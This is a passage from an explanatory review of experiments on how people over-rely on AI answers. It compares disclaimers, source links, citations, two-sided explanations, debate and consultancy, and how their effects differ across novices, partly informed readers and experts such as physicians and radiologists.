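Warnings that don't depend on the case seem less reliable. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 400 people answered logic questions and estimated numbers from images. A permanent disclaimer and highlighting of uncertain words each reduced overreliance in at least some set-ups. But in general, neither made people better at deciding when to rely on the model, and some groups became more confident after relying on it badly. In *But it sounded confident*, a study of medical chatbot advice, disclaimers had mixed effects on whether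 people wanted a second opinion.

### Sources that readers can open

Another option is to show readers the sources and let them check the answers themselves. This withholds no answers, so FA is effectively 100% and the condition becomes *a₁* < *a₀*, which means people must accept fewer wrong answers with the sources than without them.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 308 people and 12 obscure yes/no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Half of the model's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

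| Shown with the answer | Agreed when the model was right | Agreed when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

(People agreed more often with bare wrong answers than with bare right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

Showing readers only the sources lowered their agreement with wrong answers by ten points and raised their agreement with right ones by six. Adding an explanation removed most of the drop in agreement with wrong answers.

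Which display works best overall depends on how often the model is right. By these figures, people would give more correct answers with sources alone if the model were right less than about 57% of the time. Above that, they would do better with both the explanation and the sources, because the explanation's help with right answers would outweigh its harm with wrong ones. They would still accept more of the model's errors than with sources alone.

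Participants opened at least one source link in about a quarter of the cases where they could, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. When the model was wrong, participants who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not. People chose whether to click, so some of this difference may reflect how careful they were in general. The links in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Invented or irrelevant links might make a wrong answer look more convincing without giving readers a way to find the mistake.

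Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted their own answers. In the one about Brazil, the answer was "yes", but the figures given were 213 million people for the country and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People agreed with the contradictory explanations 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the consistent ones. This is a useful reduction, but people still usually accepted an answer that its own explanation disproved. With only three such explanations, the questions themselves may account for part of the difference.

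### Putting the evidence in view

Readers might use sources more if they didn't have to leave the page. Warren, Sun and colleagues (*Show me the evidence*, 2026) gave 208 people eight claims to check, each with an AI system's verdict and two short documents that opened in the same window. Of these people, 64% opened both documents for every claim. The rate was 83% among people who got no written explanation and 55 to 57% among those who got one, so some people apparently read the explanation instead of the evidence.

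Participants could either use the system's verdict or choose to do more research. They used 73.4% of the right verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones. Explaining the verdict or the system's uncertainty did not reliably change these rates. Warren and colleagues suggest that access to the evidence kept the explanations from causing overreliance. That is plausible, but the experiment had no comparison group without access to the evidence. The 35.7% rate is also not comparable with Kim's much higher figures, because choosing to do more research is easier than committing to the opposite answer.

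The system's stated certainty, by contrast, did affect people. They used 62.6% of its high-certainty verdicts and 46.5% of its low-certainty ones, although the researchers had chosen the claims so that half of the verdicts in each group were wrong.

The form of the evidence also affects which mistakes readers make. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three aids for judging AI answers: the original document, passages retrieved from it, and an explanation by a language model. People were faster with the passages or the explanation than with the document alone, and their overall accuracy was no lower. But people with the explanation relied on the AI more and were worse at detecting its errors. People with the passages tended instead to reject right answers, perhaps because a passage did not always contain enough to confirm them.

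### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

In these experiments many people skipped the sources or had little background for judging them. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, avoided both problems. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered each question alone, then saw the answer of an AI system that cites guidelines and textbooks. They had to rate whether each cited passage supported the AI's answer, and could then change their own.

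The physicians' accuracy over the 736 decisions rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. The study had no group that saw the answer without citations and no group that only had a second chance to think, so the gain cannot be credited to the citations alone.

To look behind the average, Chanda and colleagues used two measures, each of which counts only the cases where the physician or the AI had been right and the other wrong:

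- *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which the physician switched to the AI's answer, when the physician had been wrong and the AI was right.
- *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases in which the physician kept the original answer, when the physician had been right and the AI was wrong.

Ideally both would be 100%. A physician who always follows the AI scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

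| | All cases | At least one citation seemed to support the AI | No citation seemed to support the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 110 of 171 (64%) | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Relative self-reliance | 31 of 48 (65%) | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, but almost never when no citation seemed to support it.

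Chanda and colleagues point out that a cited passage can discuss the right disease and drug without containing the fact needed to answer the question. A reader may take the shared topic as proof and accept a wrong answer.

The physicians had reason to pay attention to the citations. On the 192 questions that three physicians rated, the AI was right 92.9% of the time when most of them saw support for its answer in the citations and 65.8% when they did not. These percentages imply that about 11 of the 24 wrong answers had apparent support. Used as a checker, apparent support would have a false acceptance rate of about 46% and a false rejection rate of about 15%. Physicians found the wrong answers with apparent support hard to resist.

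This is an association in small groups. The 95% confidence intervals for self-reliance run from 17 to 53% with apparent support and from 79 to 100% without it. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain. The researchers also did not randomly assign good citations to answers. Physicians rated the passages after seeing the AI's answer, so those already persuaded by it may have rated the passages more generously. The ratings would then be partly a result of persuasion rather than its cause. An experiment that randomly paired right and wrong answers with supporting, merely related and contradicting passages could settle this.

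### Marking the claims that lack support

If readers mistake a related passage for proof, a system could check each claim against its source for them. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) does this for answers to questions about scientific papers. It splits an answer into separate claims, matches them with claims and evidence in the papers, and marks the unsupported ones. It also lists claims from the papers that the answer left out.

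Twenty-six researchers used PaperTrail to edit text that a language model had written, and did a similar task with ordinary citations. They trusted the model significantly less with PaperTrail, but they didn't rely on its text any less. They changed about as much of it and were about as confident in the result. Martin-Boyle and colleagues attribute this to limited time, a crowded screen and the effort of rewriting. The amount of editing doesn't show whether the changes were right, so some participants may have corrected more errors with PaperTrail without making more edits.

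## Showing readers the case against the answer

A checker can write down objections to the answer and let the reader decide, rather than give a verdict. A *two-sided explanation* gives arguments both for and against the model's answer.

In the bolt example from the first section, a useful objection to the 96% would point out the switch from sound bolts to flagged ones. The manager might never have found this mistake alone, but could confirm it in seconds by rereading the original figures. A verdict of "rejected" with no reason would give the manager nothing to check. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) cites earlier work in which people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they also saw a model's critiques.

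However, a model asked for objections will usually produce some even if the answer is right. For example, the objection "The scanner may be badly calibrated" applies equally to an answer of 96% and an answer of 11%. Objections help readers tell right answers from wrong ones only if those to wrong answers are more convincing. Otherwise, readers become more sceptical of right and wrong answers alike.

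### Checking facts with arguments for both sides

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test. Eighty crowd workers each judged whether 20 claims were true. Half were, and other people had written the claims to be hard to judge. One group of 16 workers saw only the claims. The other groups also saw either ten Wikipedia passages, a verdict and explanation from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), both of these, or ChatGPT's arguments for and against the claim.

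People judged 59% of the claims correctly without help, 73% with the passages and 74% with the explanation. The explanation looked like the better aid, because people needed about one minute per claim with it and two and a half with the passages. But it did much worse on the claims that ChatGPT got wrong:

| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
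|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Passages, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation followed it 65% of the time. Arguments for both sides raised their accuracy on these claims by 21 points but lowered it by 14 points on the others. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the model is wrong. Let *G* be the gain on wrong answers, *L* the loss on right ones, and *e* the share of answers that are wrong. Two-sided explanations then lead to more correct judgements if

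**e > L / (L + G)**

Here the threshold is 14 / 35, or 40%. ChatGPT's verdicts were wrong on only 22% of the claims, so people would have judged more claims correctly with the ordinary explanation. But if accepting an error is five times as bad as doubting a right answer, *G* counts five times and the threshold falls to about 12%, which reverses the result.

The group that read arguments for both sides did not see ChatGPT's own verdict, so some of the difference may be due to the missing verdict rather than the added objections. This group also did not do significantly better than the people who read the passages.

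Si and colleagues also asked people how they had decided. In 41.8% of cases they chose the side that seemed more convincing, and in 26.9% they noticed that both sides supported the same answer. ChatGPT sometimes failed to argue the side it was given, or argued it absurdly. Its case against the true claim that Neptune has more than 13 moons was that Neptune has 14. Other bad arguments were harder to spot. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in career wins. The supporting text repeated this and the opposing text ranked him fifth, so readers who didn't know the ranking had to choose between two equally confident statements.

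Better models will make fewer blunders like the one about Neptune, so readers will lose a useful clue to which side is wrong. But they should also find more of the real errors, and it's hard to predict which change will matter more.

### Exam questions that readers mostly cannot solve

In May 2026, Palod and colleagues tested two-sided explanations on people who could follow an argument but probably couldn't have produced it. They asked high school graduates to judge the reasoning model DeepSeek R1's answers to maths, physics and chemistry questions from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

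Five groups of 25 people judged the model's answers. One group saw only the answers, and each of the other four also saw either the model's reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a one-sided explanation or a two-sided one. False trust is the share of wrong answers among those that people judged correct.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Overall accuracy | False trust |
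|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

(The overall accuracies differ by up to 1.3 points from what the acceptance rates imply.)

People with two-sided explanations accepted the fewest wrong answers. But the paper's figures don't support its conclusion that only these explanations improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. People who read the trace had the same overall accuracy. Those who read the summary also accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw only the answer.

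By the paper's own measure, false trust was highest when people saw only the answer, although the paper also states that traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust compared with the answer alone. One-sided explanations led people to accept more wrong answers, but they increased the acceptance of right answers by more, so the wrong share of accepted answers fell. Palod and colleagues suggest that people who saw only an answer knew too little to judge it.

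Even the lower acceptance of wrong answers could be due to chance. The two-sided group's rate was 7.3 percentage points below the answer-only group's and 11.1 points below the one-sided group's. But each rate in that column is based on about 100 judgements, so the margin of error for the difference between two groups is about 14 points.

The one-sided and two-sided texts also differed in tone. For the one-sided text, the model was asked why the answer *is* correct, while for the two-sided text it was asked why the answer *might* be correct and why it might not. Some of the extra caution may therefore come from hedged wording rather than from the objections.

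The paper includes a two-sided explanation of a correct answer to a calculus problem. The case for the answer works through the calculation. The case against it lists mistakes that someone could have made, such as a wrong sign that would have led to another of the options, but identifies no actual mistake. A reader who can follow the calculation can dismiss this list, but others may be left with doubts. The effect of the explanations did vary with how familiar people were with a question.

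In 83.0% of cases, people said one-sided explanations helped them understand how the model had reached its answer, compared with 72.4% for two-sided explanations and 56.5% for traces. A developer who chose a display by these ratings would pick one-sided explanations, even though people accepted the most wrong answers with them.

### Two models argue and a person judges

In a *debate*, two models argue for opposite answers, usually over several rounds, and a judge decides between them. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise models more capable than themselves. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie.

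Researchers often compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question the model. The researchers assign the answer, and it is wrong in half the cases.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) tested both methods on claims about science and technology. In one debate, two instances of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The first argued that the government had banned such flights, and pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. The second argued that the government had dropped its research because the technology wasn't viable, and that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist.

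People chose between the two claims before and after the debate or consultancy. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| | People | Right before → after | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% → 57.6% | 34 of 38 (89%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% → 48.8% | 23 of 41 (56%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |

Debate improved accuracy significantly, but consultancy, which used a single persuasive model, did not. People were no better at correcting their wrong answers after a debate than after a consultancy. Debate did better because people rarely gave up right answers. After a consultancy, nearly half of the people who had started with the right answer switched to the wrong one, yet average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

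The debate group also started ten points lower, below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve. The two groups' final scores differ by less than nine points, a difference that could be due to chance.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found a similar pattern with claims about COVID-19. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on the disease and 34 sceptics, who took part in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. GPT-4o played all the advisers and could cite sources. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and slipped from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. (The paper's headline figures of 15.2 and 4.7 points for mainstream and sceptical judges compare final accuracy under the two methods. Debate itself raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups.)

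Here too, debate mostly helped by keeping judges from abandoning right answers. Among judges who started out right but unsure, 11.8% switched to the wrong answer after a debate and 40.7% after a consultancy. The share of wrong answers that judges corrected did not differ significantly between the two methods at any level of initial confidence.

The comparison is harsh on consultancy, though, because few people would use a model that argued for the wrong answer half the time. In the paper, judges were right in about 84% of sessions when the consultant argued for the right answer and in 37% when it argued for the wrong one. If people reacted the same way to a more reliable consultant, one that was right more than about 70% of the time, they would be more accurate than the judges were with debate, but they would still accept most of its errors.

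Debate doesn't reliably improve accuracy when the judge is another model. In tests by Carro and colleagues, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.8% to 90.4%, but lowered that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the other models they tested without an assigned prior belief showed no significant change.

### When the model is usually right

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) used a more realistic error rate in *Confirmation bias*. They gave 192 people four difficult questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the artificial language Lojban. The model's direct answer was right on three of the four, and people knew it was usually but not always right. Everyone could question the model before giving a final answer, and half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers.

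| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People before any help | 55% |
| People who questioned the model | 69% |
| People who also read arguments for both answers | 73% |
| Model alone | 75% |

People who read both arguments had a four-point advantage, but the planned test showed no significant effect of the arguments on how much people improved. Anyone who copied the model's direct answers would have scored 75%.

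The arguments made people defer less. On average, people who had read them raised their odds on the model's answer about threefold during the experiment, compared with fivefold for people who had not. They were also more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, and Recchia and colleagues found no matching loss of accuracy on the questions it got right. This is encouraging, but the researchers had not planned that analysis, and each person saw only one question that the model got wrong. People who had read both arguments also gave probabilities for their final answers that matched the truth less well, probably because confidently deferring to a model works well when it is right 75% of the time.

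Some people found their own objections by questioning the model. The researchers examined 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer even though the model's direct answer was wrong. In 40 of these, the person drew out contradictions, pieced together useful information, or both. In another 20, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation. Catching contradictions will work less well when a model's arguments for a wrong answer are consistent.

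In a second experiment, 106 freelancers judged 48 answers each and spent up to about 20 minutes researching each one online. Half of them also received a list of questions GPT-4 had written, which they could research to test its answer. Experts thought that whenever the answer was wrong, at least one of these questions was likely to point a non-expert in the right direction. The lists still didn't help. People who had them scored 73%, and the others scored 74%.

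### Why the results differ

Objections probably help most when they contain information that the reader lacks. Someone who doubts that supersonic airliners existed can learn about Concorde from a debate. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works better for supplying missing information than for changing an existing belief. They also cite earlier experiments with questions about a long text. Short debates didn't help when the judges lacked full access to the information, but debate did better than consultancy when the debaters could use a text hidden from the judge. The list of possible calculus mistakes, by contrast, gave readers little they could use to judge the answer.

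*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations made people rely more on a model's predictions, but much of the added reliance was on wrong predictions. People spent the most time on the most persuasive explanations, yet their accuracy hardly changed. If both sides of a debate become more persuasive without becoming more informative, readers may have more to read but no better basis for choosing between them.

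An opposing case also has less effect on readers with strong prior beliefs. In the COVID-19 experiment, judges who were wrong but unsure corrected themselves after 61.5% of debates, while those who were wrong and confident did so after 33.3%. Confidence can also help, because a confident reader who is right is harder to mislead. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* makes the similar point that resisting a model's advice can help when the advice is wrong and hurt when it is right.

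Reading the case against an answer also takes effort. Each session in the COVID-19 experiment took about 11 minutes, and the participants were paid. Carro's debates could run to 600 words on a single claim. Few people would read that much before acting on an everyday answer, and a reader who skims may notice only that the model has listed some reasons for doubt.

Objections are most likely to do harm when they make right answers look doubtful. In the exam experiment, people accepted right answers 6.3 percentage points less often with two-sided explanations than with one-sided ones, and wrong answers 11.1 points less often. By the formula above, two-sided explanations would lead to more correct judgements if more than about 36% of the answers were wrong. That is close to the 40% from the fact-checking experiment, though both figures are rough. Many models are wrong far less often than that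 on the questions people usually ask.

A system could therefore show objections only when an answer is doubtful. Si and colleagues propose a similar system, which would show an explanation when an answer is probably right and the original passages when it is probably wrong. The checker in the first section's example could identify the doubtful answers. Of the 900 answers it accepted, 15.6% were wrong, well below either threshold. Of the 100 it rejected, 60% were wrong, so objections would probably help there. But readers may soon notice that objections appear only beside doubtful answers. They could then assume that any answer with objections is wrong, without reading them, and trust the 140 wrong answers shown without objections even more.

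## How the effects differ between novices, partly informed users and experts

An objection helps only readers who can test it. If a note points out the mistake in the bolt example, a statistician with no factory experience can confirm it at a glance, but an engineer who has studied cracked steel for thirty years may need longer or may not see the point at all. The engineer is closer to a novice on this question, though most studies would count them as the expert.

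The words "novice" and "expert" cover several traits that don't always go together:

- knowledge of the subject, such as what makes steel crack;
- the ability to check this particular answer, which also takes time and evidence (a physician who reviews an AI scribe's note without the recording has the knowledge but lacks the evidence);
- training about AI, such as knowing that models invent citations;
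- willingness to check, which the lawyers who signed filings with invented cases lacked.

Ease of checking seems to matter in its own right. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people deferred to a machine more when its output was harder to verify.

### Students who said they knew the answer

In the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues, people rated their familiarity with each problem before they saw the model's answer. The table gives the share of answers they judged correctly. Half of the model's answers were wrong, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

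| Shown with the answer | Knew the answer | Thought they might solve it with more time | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| One-sided explanation | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

People who thought they might solve a problem did best with the two-sided explanation. People who could not solve it did better with the trace, the summary or the two-sided explanation than with the answer alone, but a one-sided explanation hardly helped them. When they read a one-sided explanation, 53.6% of the answers they accepted were wrong, so their approval was not a useful sign that an answer was correct. People who knew the answer did best with no text and much worse with the two-sided explanation.

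That last result is the least certain. The paper does not give the number of judgements behind each percentage, but its figures are consistent with 8 correct out of 13 for the 61.5% and 28 out of 35 for the 80.0%. Two more correct judgements would have raised the 61.5% to 77%. The middle column has more data, with about 57 correct out of 89 for the two-sided explanation and 46 out of 97 for the answer alone. This difference is slightly larger than chance would usually produce, but the calculation treats the judgements as independent even though each person made eight. The gains among people who could not solve the problem may well be due to chance.

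People who said they knew the answer had to write it down before they saw the model's, while everyone else saw the model's answer immediately. The first group's good results may come partly from having a written answer to compare with the model's, not only from knowing more.

The summary did almost no harm to people who knew the answer but was the least useful text for those who thought they might solve the problem. Perhaps a reader with a solution in mind can easily compare it with a short summary, while a half-informed reader needs the steps the summary leaves out.

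### Tutors who followed the model less

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 online workers who were not tutors. Both groups judged whether a tutor's message to a student was effective praise. Effective praise credits the student's effort on something specific, so "Good job" does not count. After a short lesson on this, participants judged 20 messages without help and 80 with a verdict from GPT-4, sometimes with written reasons or highlighted words. The researchers set the model's accuracy at 80%.

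The figures with AI in the table are averages over the four ways of displaying the verdict, calculated from the paper's results.

| | Tutors, without AI → with AI | Novices, without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 69.6% → 71.6% | 71.4% → 75.5% |
| Errors on messages the model got wrong | 51.6% → 69.6% | 53.6% → 79.6% |
| Errors on messages the model got right | 25.1% → 18.1% | 22.3% → 10.8% |

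The novices followed the model more and were more accurate, although they also adopted more of its errors. Copying all of the model's verdicts would have given 80% accuracy, more than either group achieved.

The tutors were mostly more sceptical of the model than the novices were, rather than better at spotting bad advice. Since there were only two possible verdicts, the table also shows how often people followed the model. Tutors followed 82% of its right verdicts and 70% of its wrong ones, while novices followed 89% of its right verdicts and 80% of its wrong ones. The gap between right and wrong advice is therefore 12 points for the tutors and 10 for the novices. Written reasons made participants more likely to follow the model whether it was right or wrong, and highlighting made no reliable difference in either case.

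This kind of scepticism helps overall only when the model is often wrong. Compared with the novices, the tutors did 10.0 points better where the model was wrong and 7.3 points worse where it was right. If both groups reacted to a less accurate model as they did to this one, the tutors would do better overall once the model was wrong more than about 42% of the time.

The study is weak evidence about real expertise because the tutors did no better than the novices when neither group used AI. The tutors were also much younger, with an average age of 22, compared with 39 for the novices. The novices gained more from the AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

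Physicians, too, can fail to benefit from good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not measure why access to the model helped the physicians so little. They may have dismissed correct suggestions or asked the wrong questions.

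### Experience in breast imaging

Experience should help more when it bears directly on the task. The same review reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw a suggested rating for each image and believed it came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

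| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced readers were more than twice as accurate as the inexperienced ones, but they still gave the wrong rating more often than the right one. A hospital that tested its staff only with correct suggestions would have missed this difference between the groups.

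The experiment predates assistants based on language models. Its suggestions were simulated and were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the result. It therefore shows that experienced readers can be misled, but not how often a real tool would mislead them. In another experiment in the review, the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert.

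Experts can also make the omission error described in the first section, missing a problem because the AI didn't flag it. Ten readers from the British breast-screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 71% working alone and 39% with the AI. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately chosen many cases the AI got wrong.

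In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented cases written by ChatGPT-4 Turbo and edited by two radiologists. Each case described the patient and the imaging findings in words, and included an "AI estimated malignancy risk" with a short interpretation. For each case, half of the residents saw a sound estimate and half saw a misleading one. Ten residents were in their first three years. The other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a rotation in breast imaging.

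| | Sound estimate | Misleading estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage residents, correct rating | 57.3% | 38.7% |
| Early-stage residents, correct next step | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced residents, correct rating | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| Advanced residents, correct next step | 90.7% | 89.3% |

The residents chose a next step, such as biopsy, more imaging or routine screening. When the AI underestimated the risk of a cancer, early-stage residents chose the right step in 12 of 25 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when the estimate was sound. Advanced residents were hardly affected.

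Early-stage residents did notice a problem with the misleading AI estimates. Their median confidence fell from 4 out of 5 for sound estimates to 3 for misleading ones, compared with a fall from 5 to 1 among advanced residents. Some early-stage residents apparently doubted the estimate but followed it anyway, perhaps because they had no firm judgement of their own to use instead.

Nobody worked without an AI estimate, so the study can't separate the benefit of good estimates from the harm of bad ones. It also can't show whether the rotation or the extra years made the difference. Each group had only ten people.

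Very experienced radiologists were swayed and the fourth-year residents were not, possibly because the residents read a written description of the findings and only had to apply the rules to it, whereas the radiologists had to interpret the image itself. The misleading estimates were also far off, by 33 to 80 percentage points, and the scoring grouped the ratings into three broad bands. If this explanation is right, the residents did better because their answers were easier to check and the errors easier to see, not because they knew more than the radiologists.

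### Twenty hours of training about AI

Physicians with general training about AI still follow wrong advice. The randomized trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested this in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output critically. They had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendation for each. One group received unaltered recommendations, while the researchers inserted errors into three of the six for the other group.

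Three physicians scored the reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with the flawed set.

These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the errors did not lower scores on those cases, the loss on the cases with flawed advice was about 28 points. Consulting ChatGPT was also optional, and according to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the physicians in both groups did so.

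The trial shows that this course did not make physicians immune to wrong advice. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial does not show whether it helped. To measure the effect of training, researchers would need four groups, trained and untrained physicians with sound and flawed advice, and would compare how much flawed advice lowered the performance of trained and untrained physicians. The trial also had no group that worked without ChatGPT, so it does not show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

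The traffic-light trial by Qazi and colleagues has the same gap, since all 72 of its physicians had AI training. The on-screen cues still improved their reasoning, so trained physicians can evidently benefit from help with individual cases.

What people learn about AI probably matters more than whether they have taken a course on it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes an experiment in which the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students responded to its diagnostic advice. In another, people who read where a particular system tends to fail became better at catching its errors in three subject areas. A physician who knows only that models make mistakes has no reason to doubt one answer more than another, but one who knows that a model often leaves out questions about medication can check for that omission.

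### Who checks at all

Knowledge helps readers only if they use it. The review of organisation-backed advisors (chatbots that a company, hospital or employer offers in its own name) separates four things that experiments often conflate: being sceptical of an answer, trying to check it, succeeding, and relying on it. Nearly all of the studies it covers measured reliance, and few measured scepticism directly. Someone who accepted a wrong answer may therefore never have checked it, or may have checked it and found nothing wrong.

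Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, recorded how people checked a chatbot's answers. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with the chatbot's answer, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants could search the web or use any other tool, and a browser extension logged the pages they opened.

Most people were consistent in whether they checked answers: 82 opened at least one source other than an AI tool for every one of the six questions, and 63 never opened one. Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on whether people looked elsewhere, so they spent much of their checking on correct answers and left many wrong ones unchecked.

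People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open other sources, and preferred to ask the same chatbot more questions. One participant wrote, "I use chatgpt through my day, so I kind of blindly trust it". However, the researchers measured trust after the task, so part of the link may exist because people who checked and found errors then trusted chatbots less.

Checking more ordinary web pages did not predict more correct answers. The researchers had picked questions on which online sources conflict, so a search could easily lead to the same mistake. People who often consulted other AI tools were more accurate overall, but they did no better on the questions where they consulted those tools more than usual. The habit may be more common among people who are good at such questions.

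Chatbot literacy, measured by how well people said they knew various AI terms, did not predict whether they checked the chatbot's answers. But when the chatbot was wrong, people with higher literacy were more likely to find the right answer. Yazan and colleagues suggest that this literacy helps people evaluate what they find.

People who felt familiar with a topic did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. One question was which non-primate animals first showed that they recognise themselves in a mirror. The correct answer was bottlenose dolphins, from a 2001 study, but the chatbot answered Asian elephants, the subject of a more famous study from 2006. Someone who vaguely remembers the elephant study will think the chatbot's answer confirms what they remember. A novice has no such memory, and a specialist knows that the dolphin study came first.

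In the exam experiment, by contrast, people who said they knew the answer did best. This apparent contradiction may arise because feeling familiar with a topic is weaker than having a solution ready, and because the questions here were designed to have tempting wrong answers.

The chatbot's tone had an effect as well. Half of the participants used a version that began with "Amazing question!" and added emojis. They agreed with its wrong answers more often than the others agreed with a neutral version. Their accuracy on those questions was not detectably lower, so it is uncertain how much harm the friendliness did. (Many people also dropped out when asked to install the extension, and those who stayed may be unusual.)

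### What each kind of reader seems to need

These experiments did not match different checks to different readers, so what follows is inference from their results.

Novices who cannot test an answer depend on its quality, so lowering the false acceptance rate before they see the answer will probably help them more than any text shown beside it. In the tutoring experiment, novices gained from following a model that was usually right, even though they adopted most of its errors. If the system withheld doubtful answers or sent them to an expert, novices could keep much of that gain without judging the answers themselves. But an accurate model does not guarantee good results. The review of organisation-backed advisors describes an experiment in which lay people using leading models identified medical conditions less often than the models did alone, and no more often than people using their usual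 resources.

Partly informed readers can follow an argument they could not have produced. They probably benefit most from an objection that names one fact or step they can test. Facts they half remember may also mislead them, so a display could show the tempting wrong answer and explain the error, for example that the elephant study came five years after the dolphin study.

The danger for experts is that they see the model's answer before they use their own knowledge. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues cite several studies recommending that clinicians write down their own decision first. This is sensible but not enough, because the physicians in the dermatology study did so and still usually gave up a correct answer when a citation seemed to support the wrong one. Experts therefore also need evidence that did not come from the model, such as the recording, the image or the full guideline. This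 evidence could also help when the expert is wrong, since in the COVID-19 debates confident people were the least likely to correct a mistaken view. A check that only adds doubt could make experts reject even more good advice.

Some readers at every level of expertise won't check answers. About a third of Yazan's participants never opened an ordinary web page, although they had a search button. Links and optional explanations do little for such readers, who depend on whatever the system does automatically.

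A system usually has no information about a reader's expertise, and the same physician may be an expert on one question and a novice on the next. Asking readers how familiar they are with a topic is risky, because they may overestimate their familiarity, which is part of the problem. Asking for their own answer before showing them the model's would reveal more, and any disagreement would identify a case to check more closely. But this takes time, and readers with no idea of the answer could only guess.
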